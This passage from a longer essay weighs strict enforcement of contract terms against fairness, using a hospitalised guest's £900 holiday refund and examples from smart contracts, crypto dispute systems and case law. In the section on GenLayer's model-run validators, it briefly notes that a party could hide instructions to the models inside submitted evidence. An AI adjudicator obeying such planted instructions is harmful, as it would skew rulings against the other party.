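Every rule covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should. Antonin Scalia, a US Supreme Court justice and prominent defender of deciding by rules, admitted in an essay in the Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory* that "every rule of law has a few corners that do not quite fit". In a review of Schauer's *Playing by the Rules*, DeCew gives the example of a ban on drinking under the age of 21, which misses the people over 21 who can't drink responsibly. She reports that Schauer does not regard such rules as defective, and that for him a bad fit only raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

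An adjudicator could try to avoid the problem by following the purpose of a rule instead of its words. *Formalism* argues that purposes have further purposes behind them. The no-refund term is presumably there to protect the company against an empty flat. The flat did not stay empty, so that purpose supports a refund. But the company wants to avoid empty flats in order to make money, and that purpose supports keeping the £900. The adjudicator has to stop somewhere, and both sides could at least see the words of the term in advance.

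A more detailed rule would often be better. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act, so a rule can be complicated and still fixed in advance. The company's terms could promise to refund whatever it earned from reletting, up to the original price. Software could apply that as easily as the 14-day limit, and the guest would get her £850. But the company writes the terms and benefits from the present one.

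Schauer also describes a less rigid kind of rule-following, which he thinks is common among American judges. They follow a rule unless a quick look turns up a very strong reason not to, so they accept slightly wrong results but not outrageous ones. The philosopher Gerald Postema objected that this is no different from weighing the value of the rule against everything else. Schauer replied that a judge who weighs everything afresh can decide that the rule counts for nothing in a particular case, whereas under his approach the rule always keeps some force. He added that when decision-makers reconsider their own role, they usually end up with more power.

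The same problem would arise with an AI adjudicator. A developer could tell it to depart from the terms only when the result was outrageous, but the model would have to interpret "outrageous". If it classed keeping £900 from a woman in hospital as outrageous, the instruction would have made little practical difference to the guest's case. The developer could narrow the meaning with examples, but enough of them would start to turn the instruction back into a rule.

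Gaps in a contract create a different difficulty. Suppose the guest had asked to move her stay by a month, and the terms covered cancellation but not changes of date. A literal reading would not show whether she had cancelled. *Formalism* distinguishes between closed and complete systems. A system is closed if it can decide cases using only its own rules, and complete if it has an answer for every case that comes up. Arithmetic is closed, since its rules are enough to add 97 and 53, but it cannot answer what to do about poverty. A booking contract may likewise be incomplete, with an answer for most cancellations but none for a change of date.

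Strict enforcement cannot fill that gap, but it rules out some ways of filling it. If the words of a rule allow several readings, Schauer would let the decision-maker choose the one that best serves the rule's purpose. English law also has tests for adding a term that the parties left out, for example because the contract would not work without it. These tests require judgement, so a strict AI adjudicator would have to exercise some or pass the case to a human. It should not treat the absence of a rule about changing dates as a rule against refunds.

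### The booking under strict enforcement

If the adjudicator goes by the record, the guest loses, and the company keeps her £900 as well as the £850 from reletting. The adjudicator might check that the log was accurate, but it would have no reason to ask why she cancelled.

Section 62 of the *Consumer Rights Act* complicates this, because it makes the company's right to the money depend on whether the term is fair. Someone worried about predictability or mistakes might want the adjudicator not to decide that question, since the fairness test includes good faith, a standard that an AI could misjudge. But the argument from authority supports deciding it. Parliament decided that unfair terms do not bind consumers, so an adjudicator that enforced one would be substituting its own policy for Parliament's, which anyone who objects to an AI rewriting entitlements should also oppose.

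A strict adjudicator therefore has to apply the fairness test. The guest has a slightly better argument, because the term ignores the company's ability to relet the flat. If the term fails, the company keeps about £50 and repays about £850. A guest who cancelled at the same time because she had changed her mind could challenge the term on the same ground. If the term passes, the company keeps the full £900, even if the adjudicator has seen the hospital's letter.

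## Smart contracts: what happens when enforcement is automatic

Smart contracts are the closest thing to a real test of strict enforcement. A smart contract pays out when its conditions are met, whereas even a strict human judge has to look at the case and apply the rule, and might hesitate. In some designs, nobody can stop the payment.

### How an escrow contract pays out

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds money until a condition comes true. A smart contract can do the third party's job. For the holiday booking, it might work like this:

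1. The letting company puts a program on a blockchain. The program contains the price, the arrival date, each side's account address and the rule that a guest can cancel free of charge until 14 days before arrival.
2. The guest sends it £900 in a stablecoin, a digital token that is supposed to keep the value of an ordinary currency. From then on, neither side can move the money except in the ways the code allows.
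3. If she cancels, an oracle reports this to the program. An oracle is a feed that supplies outside facts to a smart contract. The contract can't look them up itself, because many computers run the same program and all of them must get the same result.
4. If the report arrives before the deadline, the program returns the £900.
5. If it doesn't, somebody (usually an automated service) tells the program to settle once the deadline has passed, and the program pays the company.

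The guest in hospital cancels four hours late, after the program has paid out. Her legal entitlement hasn't changed. If the no-refund term is unfair under section 62 of the *Consumer Rights Act*, a court can still order the company to repay about £850. But she has to find the company, sue it and collect the money. In the ordinary version of the booking she had also paid in advance, but a platform employee could have refunded her or her card provider might have reversed the payment, and the smart contract removes both possibilities.

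Better code could help her by checking whether the company had relet the flat and refunding her accordingly. But the program would need an oracle to supply that information, and the obvious source is the company's own bookings calendar. Making the contract fairer in this way means relying on someone to report each additional fact honestly.

An oracle can cause heavy losses even when it reports its source accurately. In August 2026, an attacker pushed up the price of a thinly traded token about 100-fold in minutes, then used it as security to borrow $120.4 million from Tectonic, a lending service on the Cronos blockchain (Daodu, 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*). Tectonic's price feed followed the manipulated market, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto.com linked Cronos Network Claims $9.19 Million Still Unrecovered After Tectonic Exploit*.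 The lending program ran as coded, using that price.

### "Code is law"

The American law professor Lawrence Lessig popularised the phrase "code is law" in 1999 to argue that software controls what people can do online much as law does. Some supporters of smart contracts later turned it into the principle that the parties to a contract have agreed to whatever its code does. Under that principle, the entitlement recorded by the code is also the legal entitlement.

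There is a serious argument for automatic enforcement. Anyone can inspect the code before sending money, and people who share no legal system, or don't trust their own courts, can still do business. Outcomes are predictable, and nobody can grant exceptions. Someone who can reverse a theft can also reverse a donation to a banned political party, so supporters of automatic enforcement may prefer to accept some thefts. The argument is weakest on consent. Few users can read code well enough to find a flaw in it, so it is a stretch to claim that they agreed to the flaw.

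The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Its terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language. But the code sent out a member's money before reducing that member's balance, so a program could withdraw the same money repeatedly. In 2016, an attacker used this flaw to drain about 3.6 million ether (Ethereum's currency), worth $50–60 million at the time and about a third of the fund, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*.

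In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the withdrawal was legitimate because the code permitted it. That argument is hard to answer if "code is law", but most of the Ethereum community rejected it. The fund's code kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, and in July most of the network switched to software that moved the ether to a new contract, where investors could reclaim it.

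This was a hard fork, a change in the software that leaves two separate ledgers if some people refuse to adopt it. Some did refuse, and their ledger survives as Ethereum Classic, on which the investors never got their ether back. Travers Smith notes that Ethereum Classic has never attracted the same following as Ethereum. This is only partial evidence that users rejected the principle, since Ethereum's leading developers backed the fork and many users would have followed them either way.

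### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Courts have had to decide similar questions. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades on a cryptocurrency exchange run by an ordinary company. The trades did not use a smart contract, but programs made and settled them with no human involved.

Quoine ran the exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market going. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that generated those orders. The supply of orders ran down over six days. The exchange's software then treated two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

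B2C2, a trading firm, was one of the few sellers left. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for the software to use when the market was empty. The going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

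Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a court can set a contract aside if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake about its terms. Since a program doesn't know anything, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, from when he wrote the code until the trades went through. If he had set the price to exploit other people's errors, or had heard about the fault and left the program running, B2C2 might have lost. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the software working and protect the firm if something unexpected happened. The majority accepted this, and doubted that there had been any mistake about the terms, rather than a mistaken belief that the exchange would work properly. Quoine had therefore broken its contract.

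Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. The morning after the trades, B2C2's programmer emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", which suggests he thought something had gone wrong. The majority read the same email as evidence that he hadn't planned to profit from such a breakdown.

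Suppose the letting company's software listed the £900 flat for £9 and a guest's booking program booked it. The majority would ask whether the program's author had written it to look for errors, while Mance would ask whether a reasonable guest would have known at once that £9 was wrong. Mance's test looks easier to apply to AI. The majority relied on the fact that B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, so the judges could trace the price back to a person's choice. If a language model negotiates a booking, there may be no such choice behind the price.

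The majority in *Quoine* enforced a written term and left room for the defence of mistake, and neither side treated the code as the law. Fairness also affected the remedy. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much that the order would have caused the company substantial hardship, so B2C2 was limited to damages.

### Adding a judge to the code

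Some developers build a way of settling disputes into the contract. The escrow program could wait a few more days before paying the letting company, and if the guest objected, it could hold the £900 until it received a ruling.

Kleros, which launched in 2018, gets its rulings from online jurors. Candidates stake Kleros's own token, and software picks jurors from among them at random, favouring those with larger stakes. The jurors read the evidence and vote. Those who vote with the majority earn fees and may take a share of the tokens the minority loses. The losing side can appeal to a larger jury by paying more.

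The payments reward jurors for predicting the majority. They are supposed to reward honesty, on the theory that jurors who can't consult each other will each expect the others to choose the right answer. Suppose a juror gains £10 by voting with the majority and loses £20 by voting against it. She thinks the guest deserves a refund, but sees a 70% chance that most of the others will vote to enforce the deadline.

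| Her vote | Expected result |
|---|---:|
| Enforce the deadline | 0.7 × £10 − 0.3 × £20 = +£1 |
| Refund the guest | 0.3 × £10 − 0.7 × £20 = −£11 |

The juror does better by voting against her own view. Kleros's general policy asks jurors to follow the spirit of a dispute unless the contract or the particular court's rules tell them otherwise, which gives the guest an argument. But the incentive probably favours the literal reading, because the jurors all know the deadline and may have quite different ideas of what the spirit of a holiday booking requires.

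A briber could exploit the same incentive by promising that any juror who votes for the wrong side and loses will get slightly more than a winning juror. Voting for the wrong side would then pay at least as well as voting for the right one, whatever the other jurors do. If every juror reasons this way, the wrong side wins and the briber owes nothing. The jurors have to believe the promise, and an appeal could undo the result. Paying jurors a fixed salary would avoid this particular problem.

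Kleros had handled more than 1,500 disputes by the mid-2020s. Many were about whether an entry belonged on an online list, so we can infer little from them about how its jurors would treat a guest in hospital. A Mexican dispute between a landlord and a tenant was closer to the guest's case. An arbitrator put the question to Kleros jurors and adopted their answer in an award, which a court then enforced.

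UMA also relies on votes, but anyone who stakes its token can take part. Its best-known customer is Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if a given event happens. After the event, somebody proposes the result and puts up a deposit. If nobody objects within about two hours, as is usual, the market pays out. If the objections continue, UMA's token holders vote in proportion to their stakes, and those in the minority lose a small part of theirs. Voters are supposed to apply the market's written rules and any clarifications from Polymarket.

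This went wrong in March 2025, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. After about $7 million had been traded, the voters chose "yes", although the two governments hadn't signed a deal. One large holder had reportedly cast around five million tokens from three accounts, about a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own clarification, but it let the mechanical enforcement stand and refused refunds because the market had not malfunctioned.

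A few months later, traders fought over whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit before July. He had appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which some news outlets called a suit and others didn't. The market's rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting and didn't define "suit". UMA's voters settled on "no", in a market with more than $200 million of trading. The payment was automatic, but it depended on the judgement of voters, some of whom could have had money on the answer. In August 2025, UMA restricted the right to propose Polymarket results to a list of approved users. This may reduce careless proposals, but the token holders still decide the hard cases.

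GenLayer replaces the human voters with language models. Its validators, the operators who approve transactions on a blockchain, each run a model. One validator's model answers the question, and the others check whether the answer meets conditions set by the contract's developer. An appeal brings in more validators. The developer can write the instructions in ordinary language, and could tell the models either to refund guests who could not reasonably have cancelled sooner or to apply the no-refund term strictly.

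Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If five validators are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 99% of the time. If all five run the same model and make the same errors, the majority will still be right only 90% of the time. A party might also hide instructions to the models in a document it submits as evidence. GenLayer was still running test networks in 2025, so it has a much shorter track record than Kleros or UMA, and its failures are mostly still hypothetical.

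### The UK's rules for digital disputes

Parties who want a legal ruling on a smart contract can adopt the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Digital Dispute Resolution Rules* (2021), drafted by a government-backed group of lawyers and technical experts. The rules apply only if the parties agree to them in writing, which they can do with a sentence in the contract or its code.

Under the rules, the outcome of a contract's own automatic dispute process, such as a vote or a decision by an AI agent, is legally binding. The rules don't require that process to hear both sides or apply any particular test. Any other dispute goes to arbitration, where the arbitrator must act fairly, give each side a reasonable chance to argue its case and apply the law, which is English law unless the parties choose another. The other side has three days to respond to a claim. The arbitrator should try to decide within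 30 days of appointment, and neither side can appeal on a point of law.

The parties can also send a single factual question to an expert. Daily Jus' *Evaluating the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Digital Dispute Resolution Rules 1.0* (2021) suggests that an oracle could act as the expert, for instance by valuing an asset. In the booking case, the oracle might establish when the guest cancelled.

The arbitrator's most useful power is to operate, change or cancel a digital asset directly, with whatever key or password is available. An arbitrator with a key to the escrow program could send £850 back to the guest without the company's cooperation. But somebody has to give the arbitrator that key, and a contract that nobody can alter doesn't have one. Without a key, the arbitrator could only order the company to pay.

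The guest would want to avoid the automatic route. Under the taskforce's guidance, arbitration could settle whether an automatic process worked as intended, but a process that correctly applied an unfair term would have worked as intended. The rules are a contract between the parties, so they can't take away her protection under the *Consumer Rights Act*. The taskforce also wrote them for commercial disputes, in which both sides can be expected to protect their own interests.

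### When the losses are large

Communities have reversed several large thefts since The DAO. Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, in May 2025, and that Sui's validators froze most of it before the attacker could move it. According to the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025), validators with 90.9% of the stake then voted for a software change that recovered the frozen money without the attacker's signature. The change allowed only two specified transactions, and the foundation left its own stake out of the vote.

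The response to the Tectonic attack was cruder. Cronos's validators stopped the whole blockchain and restarted it from a point just before the attack, in what Cronos Network (2026) called a "validator-consensus emergency action". Daodu points out that this erased every transaction from the previous hour and 54 minutes, including those of people who had nothing to do with Tectonic. A shopkeeper who handed over goods for a payment in that period would have lost the payment. The restart reversed about $111.2 million of the borrowing, but another $9.19 million had already left the network. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reported that this money was still missing.

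Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council that can act without a vote if nine of its 12 keyholders agree. In April 2026 the council moved about 30,766 ether, worth around $71 million, out of the account of an attacker who had exploited another service, Kelp DAO. To do this, it briefly changed the network's code so that it could impersonate the attacker. Most replies to the council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) supported the decision, but several asked when the council could use this power again, and one complained that the council had published no criteria.

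The council used the power again six months later, after thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. Torpey (2026), in *Masks Off*, describes this as the largest crypto theft on record and reports that stablecoin issuers and others froze roughly $3 billion of it, using methods he compares to those of ordinary banks. Binance asked Arbitrum's token holders to return the part that the council had frozen. According to the Taiwanese news report *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (蕃新聞, 2026), Binance promised to cover the council members' liabilities without limit and to pause the transfer if a court order blocked it. *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (CoinLab, 2026) reported that the vote had reached quorum by December, with 160.6 million tokens in favour.

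Ethereum itself has been much stricter since 2016. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled code that many digital wallets shared, which locked up more than 500,000 ether, worth well over $100 million. No one had stolen the money and its owners were easy to identify, but a proposal to restore it failed after an informal vote, weighted by ether holdings, went against it. Ethereum also did not reverse the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, although some people called for it.

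So the size of the loss doesn't predict what a community will do. Practical difficulty explains part of the difference. The DAO's ether sat in one place for weeks, while Bybit's attackers quickly spread theirs across many accounts. Daodu adds that Ethereum's thousands of independent validators are hard to coordinate. But restoring the locked wallets would have been technically simple, so principle must have mattered there. It also had some effect at Flow, a smaller network. cryptonewz (2025) reported that Flow dropped plans to rewind its blockchain after a $3.9 million exploit because its partners objected, although it still restricted accounts and destroyed fraudulent tokens.

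Courts can intervene as well if someone controls the code. After a theft of about $320 million in 2022, the English High Court ordered the company behind the Oasis application to retrieve stolen assets through a known weakness in its software, as Travers Smith recounts. Travers Smith also warns that a community that acts before any court has ruled may take money from someone whose account it has wrongly linked to a theft.

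Courts don't always rule for the victim. In 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from the platform Mango Markets with a trick much like the one at Tectonic. A New York jury convicted him, but in May 2025 the judge overturned the verdict, partly because the prosecution hadn't proved that he made a false statement to a platform that lent automatically. The decision concerned criminal fraud and did not establish that he was entitled to the money.

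Most of these reversals returned stolen property to its owners, which a strict adjudicator enforcing the legal entitlement would also have done. They are good evidence against "code is law", but weak evidence that people want exceptions to valid agreements. Polymarket's traders had agreed to its process and got no refund when that process produced an answer the company disowned. The guest is in an even weaker position, because an emergency council won't meet to settle a £900 dispute. Unless her escrow contract includes a way to settle disputes, the code will enforce it strictly, and she will have to ask a court for anything else.

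## The case for weighing fairness

Schauer concedes that every rule produces wrong results in some cases, but he defends following rules anyway. Aristotle made the same observation more than 2,000 years earlier and concluded that a just judge should correct those results.

Aristotle's argument takes up one short chapter in *Book 5* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Every law is general, but on some subjects no general statement is always right. The lawmaker therefore writes down what is right for most cases, knowing that it will be wrong in a few. In those few, the judge should supply "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". Aristotle calls this correction equity. The fault lies in "the nature of the subject-matter", as another translation, *Of Equity*, puts it, and not in bad drafting. Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent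 to follow the shape of the stone.

The test suits statutes better than contracts. The letting company wrote the no-refund term for its own benefit, and if asked, it would probably have said that guests in hospital get no refund either. An adjudicator would have to ask instead what the company and the guest would have agreed if they had discussed this. They might have agreed that the company would keep enough to cover its loss and return the rest, or they might have agreed on a lower price with no refunds, and the contract doesn't show which.

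### Fairness that is already law

Courts have been correcting harsh bargains for centuries. A borrower in Tudor England might seal a bond promising to pay £200 if he failed to repay £100 on time. The common-law courts enforced the bond as written. The Court of Chancery, where the Lord Chancellor heard petitions from people those courts couldn't help, eventually limited lenders to the debt, interest and costs.

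Chancery also dealt with records that were out of date. In *Equity as Meta-Law* (2021), the Harvard law professor Henry Smith gives the example of a creditor who accepted payment and promised not to sue, but the debtor forgot to have the debt formally cancelled. On paper, the debtor still owed the money. The equity court left the document unchanged but ordered the creditor not to enforce it.

The modern rule against penalties grew out of the cases on bonds. Under the test the UK Supreme Court set in 2015, when it upheld the parking charge, a clause is a penalty if the price of breaking the contract is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. This rule might help a guest who lost £900 over a £50 loss, but it covers only breach. If the company's terms allow guests to cancel for a fee, she may not have broken the contract. Even rules against unfairness therefore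 have gaps, because a careful lawyer can draft a harsh term to fall outside them.

In *Workers Trust v Dojap* (1993), a buyer at a Jamaican land auction paid a 25% deposit but missed the deadline for the rest of the price, and the seller kept the deposit. The customary deposit was 10%, and the seller could not justify asking for more. The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, ordered the seller to repay the whole deposit, less any loss it could prove.

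*Williams v Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965) is the standard American case on unconscionability, the doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided bargain. A shop in Washington had sold Ora Lee Williams household goods on instalments for about five years. Its contract spread each payment across everything she still owed for, so she owned none of it outright until she had paid for all of it. When she defaulted soon after buying a stereo, the shop claimed the earlier goods too, and its ledger supported the claim. The appeal court held that a judge could refuse to enforce such a term if Williams had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the shop. It sent the case back for a decision on that point.

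English law has no general duty of good faith between parties to a contract, but Parliament wrote good faith into the fairness test in section 62 of the *Consumer Rights Act*, which is still the guest's best legal argument. An AI adjudicator that read only the shop's ledger or the company's bookings database would deny people their legal rights. A formalist would agree. The disagreement is about what to do when none of these doctrines applies and the result still looks wrong.

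### Equity with limits

If an adjudicator may correct anything that seems unfair, outcomes depend heavily on who the adjudicator is. John Selden, a seventeenth-century lawyer, complained that equity varied with each Chancellor's conscience, as if a foot were measured by the length of the Chancellor's own.

Smith tries to answer Selden without giving up equity. He describes equity as law about law and compares it to a temperature control, which measures the output of a larger system and adjusts it. Equity likewise acts on the results of ordinary law and sometimes overrides them. The ordinary rules can stay simple because they don't have to cover every awkward case.

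Some of those awkward cases involve many interlocking interests or conflicting rights, but the most relevant here involve opportunism. This often means technically legal behaviour that exploits a rule for benefits nobody intended, and it usually harms other people more than it helps the person doing it. In *Dudley v Dudley* (1705), the Chancellor stopped an heir from using a technicality to delay a widow's rights in her husband's land for 99 years. Lawmakers can't easily ban such tricks in advance, because a list of banned tricks also shows people which ones are still available, and Smith remarks that closing nine loopholes out of ten is sometimes no better than closing none.

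Smith's judge looks for unfairness only when something triggers the inquiry, such as a breach of custom or clear commercial morality, bad faith, or disproportionate hardship. The trigger gives the judge a reason to look past the rule and ask whether somebody is misusing it, but it doesn't decide the case. Smith rejects a general instruction to "do the right thing", which he thinks would destabilise contracts and undermine the rule of law.

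*A Safety Valve Model of Equity as Anti-opportunism*, by Ayotte, Friedman and Smith, puts part of this argument into a formal model of contracting. In the model, simple, imperfect rules work as well as possible until some people are unusually willing and able to exploit them. Equity then serves as a safety valve. If the model is right, a forum has little need for equity unless it attracts opportunists.

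A platform could copy this structure quite cheaply. Suppose it has a million disputes a year, and each costs £5 to decide by the rules and £50 to review properly for fairness. Reviewing every case for fairness would cost £50 million. Applying the rules to every case and reviewing only the 2% flagged by a trigger would cost £6 million. But Smith's own point about lists applies here. If the platform flagged any company that kept more than twice its loss, companies would learn to keep 1.9 times their loss. The triggers would therefore need to stay somewhat vague, and somebody would have to interpret them.

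*JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark for AI judgment in criminal cases, also looks for a middle position, between rigid rule application and ungrounded discretion.

### What automation might crowd out

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) worry more about what people will come to expect from judges than about any particular decision. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgement, from codified justice, which favours standardisation. Codified justice is older than AI. The article's examples include the US federal sentencing guidelines and the tables that officials use to award disability benefits, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship.

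Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to shift decisions from human discretion toward standard criteria in a self-reinforcing loop. Institutions adopt software that applies standard criteria because it is cheap and at least looks impartial. People get used to consistent results and start to see human discretion as expensive and biased, so they accept the next system more readily. Eventually, lawmakers may change the law to make it easier for software to apply. For example, a platform that began by refunding guests who had a good reason to cancel might end up refunding only those who can provide one of six listed documents.

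Van Grunsven (2026) argues in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* that law is supposed to help people notice moral problems they had missed, and that AI adjudication threatens this. An unusual case can make a judge see that an ordinary rule is cruel, but a system that recognises only its existing categories would miss that.

These worries are plausible, but the 2019 version is out of date in one respect. Re and Solow-Niederman were largely concerned with systems that rely on measurable data, and a language model can read a letter from a hospital. Cheap software is therefore no longer confined to codified justice, although in an experiment by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, GPT-4o followed precedent and was largely unaffected by sympathy. Re and Solow-Niederman's commercial argument has held up better, because companies buy most private dispute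 systems and many of them want the consistency that Arbitrus advertises.

Re and Solow-Niederman consider writing equity into the software, but don't think it would be enough, because it would not stop people from losing interest in human discretion, and people might not accept a program's exceptions as equity. They also discuss experimenting cautiously and reserving some decisions for humans, but think the most promising approach is for the government to shape the market or build its own systems.

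### Terms that one side wrote

Strict enforcement is easiest to defend when both sides chose the terms. In consumer contracts, the seller usually writes the terms and the buyer accepts them without reading them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for their 2014 paper *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to read much.

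The company also has more practice than our guest, who may dispute only one booking in her life. Marc Galanter's 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* calls parties who have many similar disputes "repeat players" and those who rarely have one "one-shotters". A repeat player can rewrite its terms after a bad result, learn how the forum works, and settle the cases it expects to lose.

Several studies have looked for this advantage in American consumer arbitration. The consumer group Public Citizen reported in 2007 that businesses had won 94% of about 19,000 California cases decided by National Arbitration Forum arbitrators. Nearly all were debt claims brought by companies, which also win most undefended debt claims in court, so the 94% doesn't by itself establish bias. In 2009, the Forum settled a lawsuit in which Minnesota's attorney general had accused it of hiding its ties to debt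 collectors. Under the settlement, it stopped taking consumer cases.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, found a similar gap at the American Arbitration Association in disputes about financial products filed in 2010 and 2011. Consumers got some relief in 32 of the 158 cases where arbitrators decided their claims, while companies got some relief in 227 of the 244 cases with company claims. Again, the two groups brought different kinds of claims.

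Drahozal and Zyontz made a fairer comparison in a study of 301 of the association's consumer cases from 2007. Consumers who brought claims won something in 51.8% of cases against repeat businesses and 55.3% of cases against other businesses, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was larger under another definition of repeat businesses, but Drahozal and Zyontz thought this might be because experienced companies settle strong claims early. Horton and Chandrasekher later studied 4,839 cases and found that the companies that arbitrated most often did especially well.

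The clearest evidence of how one side can gain an advantage comes from disputes between investors and brokers, where both sides help choose arbitrators from a random list. Egan, Matvos and Seru examined about 9,000 of these disputes and found that arbitrators with a record of favouring the industry were 40% more likely to be selected, apparently because firms knew the records and investors didn't. An AI adjudicator would remove the choice of arbitrator, but someone would still choose the model, and a company with thousands of disputes could learn how it decides.

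Together, the studies support the claim that repeat players have a modest advantage, but not that arbitrators simply rule for whoever pays them. They also can't measure how much a company gains by writing the terms, because even an unbiased arbitrator who applies a one-sided contract correctly will find for the company.

Defenders of such contracts reply that customers pay lower prices in return. The US Supreme Court relied on this argument in *Carnival Cruise Lines v Shute* (1991), when it upheld a clause that made passengers sue in Florida, reasoning that it lowered their fares. The same logic can apply to the flat. Suppose 5 of every 100 guests cancel late and the company relets each of their flats for £850. Compared with keeping only enough to cover its losses, the company makes an extra £4,250 from the no-refund term, or £42.50 per booking. If competition forces companies to pass this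 on to customers, a flat that costs £900 with the term would cost £942.50 without it.

This could happen even if nobody reads the terms, since companies that compete on the headline price will use the extra income to lower it. Russell Korobkin argued in 2003 that competition improves only the terms buyers consider, and gives sellers a reason to make the others worse. Guests who might have paid £42.50 for protection never get the choice, and those who fall ill pay for everyone else's discount. A lower price is therefore decent evidence that companies don't keep all the extra income, but much weaker evidence that guests agreed to the bargain.

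### Whose fairness, and who pays for it

An adjudicator who wants to be fair to the guest still has to choose a measure of fairness. If the adjudicator holds her to her promise, she gets nothing back. If the company keeps only enough to cover its loss, she gets £850, and if they split the income from reletting, she gets £425. An adjudicator who thinks businesses should bear the risk of a customer's illness would return all £900.

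Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, makes a similar point about bias in software, where equalising one kind of error across groups can make another kind less equal. He concludes that fairness "is not a single target" and that the public should have a say in the trade-offs. A model would choose between the four refunds according to its training, and its output might not show that it had made a choice. The platform could publish a measure instead, but that would replace the adjudicator's judgement with a more detailed rule.

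The loss of predictability matters less than it first seems if we measure it by what the company loses. After refunding £850, the company still has the £900 it planned on. But if the flat stays empty, a refund would make the company provide insurance it had not priced.

Persuasive storytelling is a more serious problem, since guests can exaggerate an illness and some write better letters than others. An adjudicator can limit this by relying on facts that don't depend on the guest's story, such as whether the company's records show that it relet the flat. The company might hide a reletting by advertising through another site, so the adjudicator would need the power to ask for its bookings. Personal hardship is harder to check.

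Refunds also change what other people pay. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Equity in Corporate Law* (2024) borrows the legal theorist Lon Fuller's image of a spider's web, in which pulling one strand creates unpredictable tension elsewhere. If all five late cancellers get £850 back, each of the 100 bookings might cost £42.50 more. If only one of the five complains, each booking might cost £8.50 more to refund the person who knew how to complain, who may well be richer and better educated than the other four. The no-refund term also redistributes money, from people who fall ill to people who don't, so an adjudicator can't avoid redistribution by enforcing it. But refunding only those who complain is a poor way to help the people who need it most.

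### When people forgive a breach

Aristotle ends his chapter by describing the equitable person, who takes less than the law allows. People sometimes behave like this. *The Promise and Perils of Empathy in Contracts* (Katz and Feldman, 2024) reports experiments on how people respond when the other party is struggling and can't keep its side of a deal. Participants' willingness to overlook the breach depended partly on whether the other party was an individual or a company, and whether the parties had formally negotiated the contract.

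*Breach Is for Suckers* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, 2010) reports experiments in which people were most outraged when they had agreed to a deal and believed that the other side had broken it deliberately and was profiting at their expense. That description fits a guest who cancels because she has found a cheaper flat, but not one who cancels because she is in hospital. People therefore appear to draw a distinction that the rule leaves out, which gives fairness some support beyond the intuitions of judges and philosophers.

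Katz and Feldman argue that empathy can save on litigation, help people renegotiate and spread losses more fairly. But they say it can also encourage inefficient behaviour, distress the forgiving party, and transfer wealth from empathetic people to those who feel no such sympathy. This transfer is awkward for a generous adjudicator, because a company that never forgives anyone would keep money that a more forgiving competitor would give up.

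Forgiveness also differs from adjudication because a landlord who lets a tenant off gives up their own money, while an adjudicator who lets the guest off gives up the company's. The experiments are better evidence that automated enforcement removes a chance to be generous. An employee who has to decide whether to pursue a sick customer may decide not to. Software that keeps the payment automatically skips that decision, so the company would have to build it in.

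### The booking when fairness counts

Under the broad version, the adjudicator asks what result would be fair, all things considered, and the guest gets most of her money back. She could not reasonably have cancelled sooner, the company lost only £50, and without a refund it would receive £1,750 for one flat. A refund of £850 is easier to justify than a full one because the company did nothing to cause her illness.

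Refunding more in individual disputes would do little to deter the company from using harsh terms. *Substituting Invalid Contract Terms* (Katz and Zamir, 2022) sets out three things the law can put in place of an invalid term: a moderate arrangement, one that punishes the stronger party, or one that keeps as much of the original as is tolerable. Suppose a tolerable term would let the company keep £450 per late cancellation, or £4,500 from ten. If it uses the no-refund term and only one guest in ten complains, it keeps £8,100 from the other nine, and comes out ahead even if the tenth gets everything back. A regulator who removes the term would do more to deter the company.

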